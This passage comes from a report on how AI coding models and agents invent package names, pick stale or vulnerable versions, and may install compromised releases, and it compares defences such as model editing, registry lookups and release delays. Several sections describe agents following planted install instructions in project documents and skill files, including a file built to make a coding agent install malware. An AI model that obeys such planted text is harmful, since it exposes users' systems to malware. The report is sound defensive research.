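Outsiders can register only some of these names. Four of the JavaScript names belong to a scope that the Ember project owns, and Socket judged that anyone could register the other 12. PyPI's security team said that 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list could be registered but did not say which.

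Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of package names both had invented by the number at least one had invented. The average was 21.9%. Li and Gao reported an average overlap of only 0.62% between their four models.

One possible reason for the gap is a difference in definition. Li and Gao describe their figure as the overlap among four models. If they counted only names that all four had invented, the comparable figure from Churilov is 4.6%, which reduces the gap to about seven times.

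Another is that weaker models produce far more one-off names, which dilute the overlap. Suppose two models share 100 invented names and each has 200 others of its own. The overlap is 100 out of 500, or 20%. If each has 5,000 others, the overlap is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%, although the number of useful targets is the same. The models Li and Gao tested in five languages invented between 33% and 53% of their packages on average, and some of the prompts demanded a package. That would produce many one-off names.

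Newer models may also invent more of the same names. Churilov suggests that model developers collect the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name or by the name of a module, and that models learn these naming habits and apply them too broadly. Li and Gao also attribute the overlap they found, 6.02% between the two GPT models and 11.13% between the two Llama models, to shared training data. But in Churilov's study, the two Claude models shared only 17.6% of their invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, shared 34.2%. Churilov could not determine why.

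### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov's study includes an accidental experiment on this question. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI and Socket the names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov published the list by mistake with the study's files, and it stayed public until 7 November. Names that fewer models had invented stayed private, apart from a few examples in the paper. If attackers were looking for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

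Attackers did not register the published names to any visible extent. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others. In the main comparison, Churilov matched published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented. None of the 87 published names in that comparison and two of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered.

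The experiment is too small to show that publishing such a list is safe. It could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The result rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, but the true rate could still have doubled. Few people seem to have seen the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one person copied the repository.

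At least one of the 25 registrations was an attack, and the npm registry removed that package and recorded it as malicious. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Researchers and security companies also register such names to protect them, and developers may happen to choose the same name for a genuine project. The study has no comparison group of plausible names that models never invent, so it cannot show that models influenced the registrations.

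The 1.1% could also exclude the names most attractive to attackers, because it covers only names that were still unregistered in April 2026, nearly three years after Lanyado's first warning. Churilov's method would have classed any name an attacker registered before then as an existing package. The study removed 161 names because a package already existed when the model mentioned them. Many are probably legitimate new packages, but some could be earlier slopsquatting.

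Churilov found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malicious package with a placeholder, which keeps anyone else from using the name. The other ten had been on PyPI, and an attacker could reuse any that PyPI has not blocked.

The 23 names do not prove that the original attackers were slopsquatting. An attacker and a model may independently come up with the same believable name, or the model may have learned the name from a tutorial or a security company's warning about the malware.

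In an August press report, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, Loupia (2026) wrote that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, with plausible names like those that models invent. Typosquatters have always used plausible names too, so the names alone don't connect these packages to slopsquatting. Someone would also have to ask models ordinary programming questions and show that the models produce the same names.

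### Two names that somebody did register

The two best-documented cases are both harmless tests, and in both the researcher registered the name first.

Lanyado repeated his 2023 study on a larger scale in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He asked four models 47,803 questions about five programming languages and found 215 invented packages that all four had suggested. One package name he came across was that of a real Hugging Face command-line tool, which users install as part of a package with a different name. Lanyado published an empty package under the tool's name, and another under a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered genuine. He also found the wrong install command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project.

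A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database attributed thousands of these installs to bad advice from AI, but the evidence does not establish that. As *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* points out, the tool exists, and only the way to install it was wrong. Someone who had heard of the tool could easily try to install a package of the same name without consulting a model, as the person who wrote the Alibaba instructions may have done. Automated builds could also account for many of the downloads. Lanyado showed that an attacker could have reached many computers through this name, but not how many of those installs resulted from a model's advice.

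In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes searching for commands that used npx, an npm tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. One package name kept appearing on GitHub, although nobody had ever published a package with that name. It combined parts of the names of two real tools for updating JavaScript code.

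Eriksen traced the name to a single change in one repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two contained the command. Other people copied the repository, and by the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it, including about 100 direct copies and a Japanese translation. One user had put it in more than 30 repositories.

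Eriksen's package was empty and harmed nobody. It was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package, and then one to four times a day for the next five days, 12 in all. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill files, since unused packages normally drop to zero. That is a reasonable inference, but the downloads could also have come from curious people or late scanners.

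This case matters more for how the name spread. In the usual description of slopsquatting, the attacker has to find a name that a model invents repeatedly. Here a model had to make the mistake only once, because people copied the file and agents treated it as an instruction. The copies could also enter a training corpus. A later model might then suggest the name after learning it from hundreds of repositories, and researchers who looked it up would find a real package.

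### How large is the danger?

The case for alarm is that the attack is cheap. Publishing on PyPI or npm is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload before it goes live. Churilov's whole test cost about $1,160 in model fees, and an attacker could find the most common names for much less. By registering a few of those names, the attacker could reach users of several companies' models. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used a similar technique to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

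Nesbitt describes another possible attack that combines slopsquatting with dependency confusion. A model may have learned the names of a company's private packages from leaked code, or may guess them correctly. If an attacker registers those names publicly, the company's own developers could install the attacker's packages. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and, as of December 2025, knew of no case.

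A sceptic could argue that attackers have rarely used invented package names. Churilov found one confirmed malicious registration among 2,282 names in six months, and neither Lanyado nor Eriksen found a victim. By comparison, the litellm maintainer takeover alone led to more than 119,000 downloads of malware in its worst hours.

Churilov's figures give a rough estimate of how often a model's answer would have mentioned a malicious package. Only some of the five models invented the one name confirmed as malicious, and such names appeared 1.7 times on average in the 199,840 answers. If the malicious package had been available throughout, about one answer in 120,000 would have mentioned it. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, about one answer in 5,000 would have mentioned a malicious package. Both rates are for test prompts, half of which a model wrote from package descriptions,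 and a mention does harm only if it leads to an install.

On this evidence, slopsquatting is a real but so far minor source of attacks. The evidence is limited, though, because a successful attack would look like any other malicious package. Investigators who find malware in a registry seldom know whether its victims typed the name themselves or copied it from a model.

The most useful missing evidence is how often people and agents try to install packages that do not exist. PyPI and npm have this in their request logs, which Nesbitt and Larson were discussing when they coined "slopsquatting". A sudden rise in failed requests for one name would show that a model had started to suggest it, and comparing the logs with later registrations would show how quickly attackers follow. But the raw logs would also give attackers a list of names to register, and Nesbitt says people have described them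 as "toxic waste".

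## Do models and agents choose safe versions of real packages?

Most of the packages that today's leading models suggest exist, but a real package can still be a bad choice. In 2021 OpenAI tested whether Codex would suggest vulnerable, malicious or typosquatted packages. The researchers judged the likelihood low overall but published no rate. Codex could seldom suggest a particular version, because Python projects usually list versions in a manifest and Codex saw only the code. But it repeated people's mistakes. It completed a typosquatted name that PyPI had already removed when the researchers typed the beginning, and it suggested a typosquatted package when they asked for it by name.

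Agents now write manifests, so they also choose package versions. A version that was a good choice when a company collected its training corpus can become a bad one if somebody finds a vulnerability in it, its maintainers deprecate the package (advise people to stop using it), or an attacker takes the package over. A model has no information about changes after its training cut-off, the date of the newest material in its corpus, unless it looks the package up. Researchers have often measured stale and vulnerable versions but have rarely studied how often agents install malicious releases.

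### Eleven kinds of fault in older models

Li and Gao built SSCGuard, a tool that turned Stack Overflow questions into prompts and checked the outside components in the resulting answers. Of its 439,138 prompts, 419,128 were coding questions. The other 20,010 asked for a configuration file for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically. These files usually call plugins, which are reusable steps that the service downloads from other people's repositories and runs.

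| Fault | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Package does not exist | 33.0% to 52.8% |
| Web domain is not registered | 1.7% to 3.4% |
| GitHub account does not exist | 5.8% to 18.0% |
| Build plugin does not exist | 70.3% to 96.0% |
| Plugin exists but the version does not | 2.2% to 9.1% |
| Plugin version name has two possible meanings | Fewer than 20 cases |
| Outside library has a known vulnerability | 4.6% to 7.0% |
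| Build configuration lets outsiders run commands | 0.1% to 2.2% |
| File is missing from a working web address | 13.3% to 23.3% |
| Package is deprecated | 2.6% to 4.7% |
| Plugin has moved to a new address | 0.4% to 0.6% |

The package rates are high partly because many of the prompts required packages. The models did worst on plugins. A nonexistent plugin normally makes the build fail, but if its GitHub account doesn't exist either, an attacker could register the account and supply the plugin. For each model, between 15% and 35% of the accounts behind nonexistent plugins could be taken over this way. Nobody could have hijacked the plugins that had moved, because all the old accounts still existed.

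The vulnerability figure covers only JavaScript libraries that a web page loads from a URL. Li and Gao compared these with a list of 64 popular libraries, but did not check whether the versions of installed packages were vulnerable. In one example, GPT-4o mini recommended axios 0.21.1, which has a high-severity flaw.

### Versions that models remember

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, checked installed packages. They gave 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to write a version beside every import and once telling it to produce a separate requirements file. The models named a version for 27% to 95% of packages when writing versions beside imports, but for only 6% to 59% when producing a requirements file.

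The models tended to choose the same old releases. Of the versions they gave for requests, a package for fetching web pages, 75% were 2.31.0, although requests has more than 50 releases. The median version that GPT-5.4 chose was about 16 months older than the model's training cut-off. Across all ten models the gap ranged from 9 to 31 months, but the researchers got some of the cut-off dates by asking the models, so those gaps are uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases dominate because they have had longer to appear in documentation and manifests.

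About 11% of the versions in the first format matched no published release. Most of these resembled the package's usual version numbers, such as 4.8.0 for opencv-python, whose real releases have a fourth number. An invented version is less dangerous than an invented package name, because an outsider normally can't publish a new version of somebody else's package, so the install fails.

When the models wrote versions beside the imports, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the tasks included at least one package version with a known CVE. These rates are higher than ordinary Python work would produce because the researchers used only packages that had at least one CVE on record. Where a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted it as vulnerable if it had a CVE. That is why the most common "vulnerable choice" was Django 6.0.1, with 400 mentions across all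 ten models, even though it came out in January 2026, after the training cut-offs of nine of them.

The distortion is larger for requirements files. GPT-5.4 named a version for only 6.45% of the packages in them, but about 22% of its packages counted as vulnerable. At least two-thirds of those must have been versions the researchers filled in. The most reliable figure for GPT-5.4 comes from the other format, where it named 95% of the versions itself and 46.2% of tasks had a vulnerable package.

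A vulnerable version can do harm only if it installs, and many did not. The share of tasks with a vulnerable package whose code also passed an installation and compatibility check was 26.3% for GPT-5.4 and as low as 7.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. The check used Python 3.12, which no longer includes a component that many old packages need to install. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers passed the check with Python 3.10 and 34% with Python 3.12. People with older versions of Python are therefore more exposed to the old package versions that the models choose.

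The training cut-off explains only part of this, since 72% to 91% of the CVEs in each model's chosen versions were public before its cut-off. Adding an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs changed the share of affected tasks by only −2.2 to +4.3 percentage points. A likely reason is that a corpus may mention a CVE in a few places while thousands of files list the vulnerable version as an ordinary dependency. A newer corpus would then help only if the newer versions appeared in it often enough.

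### Agents that can check the registry

A coding agent can look up a package's current version but doesn't always do so. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode on 60 tasks, ten for each of six package services. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a package. Each agent tried every task three times, and the researchers counted only the attempts that declared the expected package.

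| Where the package comes from | Stale versions, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Without GitHub Actions, the totals fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no install command that fetches the latest release, so both agents wrote plugin versions from memory. For example, they asked for version 4 of a common plugin when version 7 was current. On npm and PyPI, they mostly used commands that fetch the newest release. The npm result comes from only 17 attempts because the agents often wrote the feature without the expected package.

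The difference on Maven came mostly from how often the agents checked the registry. Opus checked it before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 attempts and DeepSeek in 14. Checking did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index, and once it saw the latest release of a database package but chose an older one "for predictability".

Some stale choices were sensible. For example, both agents usually picked an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7. Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the stale versions had known vulnerabilities, so 29% and 39% are not vulnerability rates. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, but other problems caused by poor maintenance may have contributed to this.

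### What agents changed in real projects

Two studies used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 GitHub projects. It checked each added or updated version for vulnerabilities that were already public when the pull request was opened.

| | Agents | People |
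|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a fixed release already existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix needed a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

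The agents' rate is far below the rates Wang and colleagues measured, mainly because the studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues tested only packages with a CVE on record, asked for a version each time, and counted CVEs published up to February 2026. Agents working in real projects can also use install commands and see which versions the project already has.

A new major version usually means that the package has changed in ways that can break existing code. Fixing the vulnerable versions that agents chose required a new major version almost three times as often as fixing those that people chose. This suggests that agents chose older versions, which would make sense if some of them came from memory.

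### Is the comparison with people fair?

Agents chose vulnerable versions at 1.5 times the human rate. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had similar tasks, so the difference does not show that agents choose worse than people would on the same work. The paper offers the human figures only as context.

People and agents probably did different work. People changed 9.6 dependencies per pull request on average and agents 1.6, so some of the human pull requests may have been large clean-ups. Someone upgrading a whole project will mostly choose current versions and fix many old vulnerabilities, which could explain both people's lower rate of vulnerable versions and their larger number of fixes. But per pull request, people introduced more than three times as many vulnerable versions as agents.

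The 924 vulnerable versions are also not independent choices, because one pull request that sets up a new project from an old template can add dozens of packages. A few such pull requests could change the rate. Some of the human pull requests may also include AI-generated code that their authors did not label.

The 2.46% mainly describes one company's agent in 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex, wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, and Claude Code wrote 459.

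### Why two studies of the same data disagree

Twist and Zhang (2026) report much less alarming results in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Only 345 (1.3%) of the 26,760 pull requests they examined from the same agents added a new dependency. Of the 2,128 dependencies in those pull requests, 75% specified a version or version range. The study did not check the versions for vulnerabilities or compare the agents with humans.

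The 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while the 2.46% is a share of the versions that agents added or updated, so the two figures are compatible. Even if each of the 924 vulnerable versions came from a different pull request, only 2.8% of agents' pull requests would have introduced one.

The two counts of added dependencies are harder to reconcile. Singla and colleagues classed 45% of agents' changes as additions, or about 24,000, which is eleven times Twist and Zhang's total. Twist and Zhang covered only four languages and left out 6,836 of the pull requests. To explain the gap, the omitted pull requests would have to average more than three added dependencies each, about 40 times the average for the rest. The two teams must therefore have counted differently.

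Neither Twist and Zhang's figure nor Singla and colleagues' is a reliable estimate of how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang may have missed many additions. Of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, they found only nine that added a dependency, although 2,847 imported an outside package. Those nine added more than ten dependencies each, which suggests the method mostly detected new projects. Singla and colleagues may have counted too many additions, for instance by counting a package once for every folder whose manifest lists it.

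The 75% is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. It includes ranges that still accept new releases, and most of the vulnerable packages in GPT-5.4's answers came from exact versions that the model gave from memory.

### Has an agent installed a compromised release?

Experiments have shown that retrieved documents and add-on instructions, such as skill files, can influence which package an agent chooses. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents followed the install instructions in a project's documents without questioning the package's name, source or version. Attackers have tried to exploit this. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October a security company described a planted file meant to make OpenAI's coding agent install a malicious package.

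An agent can install a bad release during a takeover without such prompting. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested avoided stale versions on npm by taking the newest release, but during the axios takeover this would have given them malware. The field studies cannot show how often this happens, because their pull requests predate the 2026 takeovers and the studies did not check for malicious releases.

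No one appears to have published a count of agents that installed a compromised release. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, coding agents are among the programs that install litellm as a dependency, but the company does not say how many of the downloads during the takeover came from agents.

The closest figure comes from an industry analysis, cited by Wang and colleagues, of 36,870 dependency upgrades that a model helped to recommend. About 28% of the suggested versions did not exist. Some suggestions pointed to malware, but the analysis does not show that anyone installed it.

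Companies that run agents could count how often their agents installed malicious releases by comparing install logs with the registries' lists of those releases. They may not notice these installs otherwise. According to Trend Micro, the litellm malware was discovered because a bug in it kept starting new processes until the computer crashed. Without that bug, an agent could have installed the malware, finished its task and passed its tests.

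## Which defences have been shown to work?

Researchers have shown how to stop a model from inventing package names, at least in install commands, but several of the tested measures stop working as soon as an attacker registers the invented name. They have much less evidence on how to keep people and agents from installing a malicious release of a real package, although package takeovers have done far more documented harm than invented names.

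### Changing the model itself

Spracklen and colleagues tried to stop two older models from inventing package names by fine-tuning them on answers without invented names. *PackMonitor* reports that the share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. It also reports that the training lowered their scores on HumanEval, a standard test of short programming tasks, from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama.

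Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, changed much less of the model. They collected the real and invented package names that a model gave for 50 prompts, then located the five internal components that most affected its preference for the invented ones. They added new parameters to those components and trained only these, making the real names more likely and the invented names less likely while penalizing other changes in the model's output. Training took under two minutes, and the new parameters added 731 kilobytes.

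The test covered three open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts that had produced an invented name in at least three of five attempts. On prompts not used in the editing, the share of invented packages fell from 44.2% to 15.3% on average. The share fell less in the forms in which people usually see package names, from 33.4% to 22.0% in install commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% among the packages that generated programs needed. Most HumanEval scores changed by less than two percentage points.

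A low rate of invented package names does not prove that such a method works. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1 for comparison, the model's install commands contained no packages at all, invented or real. Editing only a small part of the model avoided this problem.

The editing method also depends on its labelling rule, which counts a package name as real if the package is on PyPI and had a release before the model's training cut-off. This excludes any package an attacker registered after the cut-off. But a malicious package that is older than the cut-off and still on PyPI counts as real, so the editing could make the model more likely to suggest it. The rule also treats every genuine package first published after the cut-off as invented.

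Chen and colleagues propose, but did not test, a related defence against malicious web addresses called machine unlearning. It would weaken a model's association between an ordinary task and a harmful address.

### Restricting names as the model writes them

PackMonitor restricts what the model can write without changing the model itself. After `pip install`, it sets a token's probability to zero if no name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages could continue with that token. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry on the list, so it cannot invent a package name there.

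In tests on five open models, the share of invented packages fell to zero, from 3.3% to 8.4% before. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, which is unsurprising because the benchmark tests writing functions, not install commands.

*PackMonitor*'s guarantee covers only install commands in chat answers. The paper did not test requirements files, build configurations or coding agents. A model can still write code that imports a nonexistent module, and the user may then search for a matching package. People who use a hosted model cannot add the restriction themselves, because it works by changing probabilities inside the software that runs the model.

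The restriction also does not help the model find the right package. A model that was about to invent a name has to choose a listed one instead, and the researchers did not check whether the replacement suited the task. A list copied from the whole registry includes any malicious packages the registry held at the time. A company could use a list of packages its own staff have approved. This would be safer, but somebody would have to maintain it.

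### Giving the model more information, or a second look

Application developers can also look up real packages and add them to the model's request, a method called retrieval. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared retrieval with six other methods on eight small open models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Retrieval did best, lowering the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%.

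Retrieval lowered the rate by 10.7 percentage points in Python and by more than 23 in Ruby and Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points in JavaScript, where seven of the eight models did worse. The researchers advise checking the npm search index carefully before relying on it. Always choosing the most likely token needs no extra computation and lowered the average rate to 25.6%. Asking the model to review and revise its answer up to five times gave the same average.

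The researchers then wrote prompts that told the models to install and use packages that did not exist. The skill files that Eriksen found had a similar effect, because they gave agents a command with an invented name. On these prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model invented 77.2% of its Python packages without a defence and 11.4% with retrieval. In Ruby, its rate was still 69.8% with the best method. For the smallest Gemma model in Ruby, no method improved on the unprotected rate of 83.7%. Methods that only adjust token probabilities did badly on these prompts because they don't check whether a package exists.

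Li and Gao prompted GPT-4o mini to check the packages in its own answers. The model listed the packages, marked each as real or not, and rewrote the code using only those it had marked as real. The share of invented packages fell from 7.48% to 3.63%. A single prompt telling the model not to suggest packages that could not be found had little effect, lowering the share only to 6.43%.

The three steps also reduced the number of real packages in the answers by 15% and require several more model requests per question. The model confirms package names from memory without checking the registry, so a name can pass because it sounds familiar. Li and Gao propose a tool that would sit between the model and the developer and query the registries directly, but they did not measure how much protection it would give.

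### A real name can belong to a malicious package

A registry lookup shows only whether somebody has published a package under a name, not who published it or what the code does. If a model often invents the same name for a spreadsheet package, a tool that relies on the lookup will block that name only until an attacker registers it. A newly refreshed list for PackMonitor would then include the name too. Typosquatted packages and hijacked releases of axios or litellm also pass the lookup, because their names are registered.

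Existence checks therefore work against slopsquatting only until an attacker registers the name. They are still useful, because attackers had registered few of the names in Churilov's test. But a company may wrongly assume that a package is safe because it passes the check.

A safety check needs other evidence, such as a list of known malware. Sharma and colleagues describe two tools, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, that block an install if a malware database lists the package. How well they work depends on how quickly someone updates the database. In the axios takeover, a database updated as soon as outsiders detected the malware could have protected users for about three-quarters of the exposure window, but not those who installed axios before then.

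*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* describes a program that inspects install commands and rejects misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted and known-vulnerable packages. Sharma and colleagues report that it stopped 10 of 11 simulated attacks.

Companies could also require a person to approve every install, but agents install too many packages for careful review. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, cites measurements by Bloom, which sells security products. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. The second figure is nearly 12 a day, not counting the packages' dependencies. Nobody appears to have measured how many bad packages a human reviewer would catch at that pace.

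### Keeping agents on the newest version

YUL deals with stale versions. Some harnesses let users run a program that can block an agent's action before it happens. YUL uses this feature to read a manifest before the agent saves it and look up each dependency in its registry. It blocks versions older than the latest, ranges that exclude the latest, and packages that do not exist. The agent then receives a message with the version to use and tries again.

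Sharma and colleagues reran their tasks with YUL installed. Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first wrote a stale version, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. Unlike a prompt instruction, YUL's block does not depend on the agent following it. In one trial, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL stopped the change.

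Two of the five failures occurred because DeepSeek treated YUL's message as an attack planted in the tool's output, after YUL suggested releases newer than the model's training data. DeepSeek flagged a possible attack in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub Actions, though it usually accepted the version after checking. Opus did not flag these messages, because Claude Code instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user. Two more failures involved a way of declaring dependencies that YUL could not read, and in the fifth, the older version was needed for compatibility.

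These results measure only freshness. Sharma and colleagues did not report whether the projects still worked after the change or whether they contained fewer known vulnerabilities. YUL also accepts open-ended version ranges, so a later install may fetch a release that did not exist when YUL approved the manifest.

### Waiting before adopting a release

YUL's rule is dangerous on the day of a takeover. Suppose an agent had specified an older, clean version of axios from memory on the morning of 31 March. If npm listed the malicious release as the latest, YUL would have blocked the clean version and directed the agent to install the malicious one. A rule that accepts only releases at least three days old would have kept the agent on a clean version.

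The evidence for waiting comes from the seven takeovers described earlier that have a known or approximate exposure window. Five of those windows lasted less than a day. A one-day wait would have outlasted all five, and a three-day wait would not have outlasted any more. Users would have needed to wait more than five weeks to outlast the other two, event-stream and xz. The sample is small and includes only discovered attacks, so it supports a short delay but cannot establish the best length.

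Requiring the newest release that is at least a few days old would fix nearly all of the staleness that YUL was built to correct and still avoid most short takeovers. Waiting periods do lengthen the time a project runs on an old version, as Sharma and colleagues object, but the added time is small compared with that staleness. They cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, and three days is about 1% of that.

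Security fixes should be exempt from any delay on new releases, because waiting leaves users exposed to a flaw that attackers can now read about. Dependabot already exempts them. The exemption should depend on a public vulnerability record rather than the package's release notes, which an attacker who controls the package can write. Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes, so a company needs a separate rule for installs its agents run.

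If everyone waited, some attacks might take longer to find. An outside researcher noticed the TanStack attack within 26 minutes, and such monitoring would continue. But the litellm malware was discovered because it crashed a computer where it was installed. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive for a week. For a new package under an invented name, the waiting rule has to apply to each version, not just to the package's age, because some attackers publish a harmless version first and add the malware later. An obscure package may also go unreported for much longer than three days.

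### What registries can do

npm's placeholders and PyPI's prohibited names keep attackers from reusing the names of removed malware. Both measures usually come after an attack and protect one name at a time, but registries could also use them in advance. Obvious candidates are the names that all five models in Churilov's test invented. Prohibiting the ones that outsiders can still register would remove some of the most attractive targets, at the cost of denying those names to genuine developers. Nobody has measured how many attacks this would prevent.

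Quarantine makes a suspicious release unavailable while staff investigate. Based on PyPI's figures for the March takeovers of litellm and telnyx, quarantining the releases at the first report would have cut their exposure windows by about half. The rest of each window passed before anyone reported the malware, so faster quarantine could not have shortened it. Quarantining at the first report would also let a false report block a popular package, so the registry has to decide whose reports to trust.

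Registries have also tried to make stolen keys less useful through trusted publishing, in which a maintainer registers a particular repository and release process as an approved source. Datadog Security Labs' *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains that npm checks the build system's identity and gives it a short-lived credential for publishing that package. If the maintainer has cancelled the old permanent publishing keys, a worm that searches a developer's computer won't find one that works.

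This does not help when the attacker controls the approved source. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with the Miasma worm inside. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release process to temporary branches of the repository. The rules protecting the main branch did not stop them because they never changed that branch. npm accepted the packages, which had valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

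Bloom found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, which identified an approved repository by its name and not by its permanent ID. If the original owner had abandoned that name on GitHub, anyone who claimed it could publish the package without stealing a credential (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). More than 1,500 packages were open to this attack, with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report, according to Adebayo.

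GitHub also made approvals expire if no release succeeds within 48 hours after a maintainer sets them up, according to Smith (2026) in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*. The limit is meant to reduce hijacks through reclaimed repository names, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages, but affected packages were not necessarily malicious.

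### Checking the finished code

A program can also check generated code before the user sees it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every web address in the code against lists of known malicious sites. As far as they knew, no commercial model did this when they wrote.

General safeguards gave limited protection in tests. Even the best content filter tested missed more than nine in ten of the malicious programs, and web search cut GPT-4o's rate of malicious code by less than half. When it searched, the model had to decide for itself whether each site was safe, and scammers write their documentation to look genuine. Giving the model examples or splitting the task into steps did not help.

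Chen and colleagues did not test the address check they recommend. Their benchmark could not test it fairly, because a check using the same three security services that identified the malicious programs would catch all of them by definition. A fair test would need scam sites that the services had not yet listed. Some exist, since the audit found addresses missing from the scam lists it started with. The check would also have to avoid blocking too many legitimate addresses, and the study gives no false alarm rate.

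### Which routes each measure covers

In the table, "partly" means researchers measured an improvement but many failures remained. The entries for filters and security reminders draw on results in earlier sections.

| Measure | Training corpus | Open project | Invented name | Unsafe real package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Known malware; few vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Editing or fine-tuning the model | Not tested for malicious code | No | Partly | No |
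| Allowing only names on a registry list | No | No | In install commands, until someone registers the name | No |
| Retrieval, or asking the model to confirm | No | No | Partly, until someone registers the name | No |
| Requiring the latest version | No | No | Until someone registers the name | Stale versions, but not hijacked ones |
| Waiting a few days | No | No | If someone reports the package in time | If someone reports the release in time |
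| Blocking packages on a malware list | No | No | After a report | After a report |
| Trusted publishing | No | No | No | Stolen publishing keys, but not hijacked repositories |
| Checking web addresses | Listed addresses; effect not measured | Listed addresses; effect not measured | No | No |
| Asking for secure code | Partly; depends on the model | Partly | No | No |
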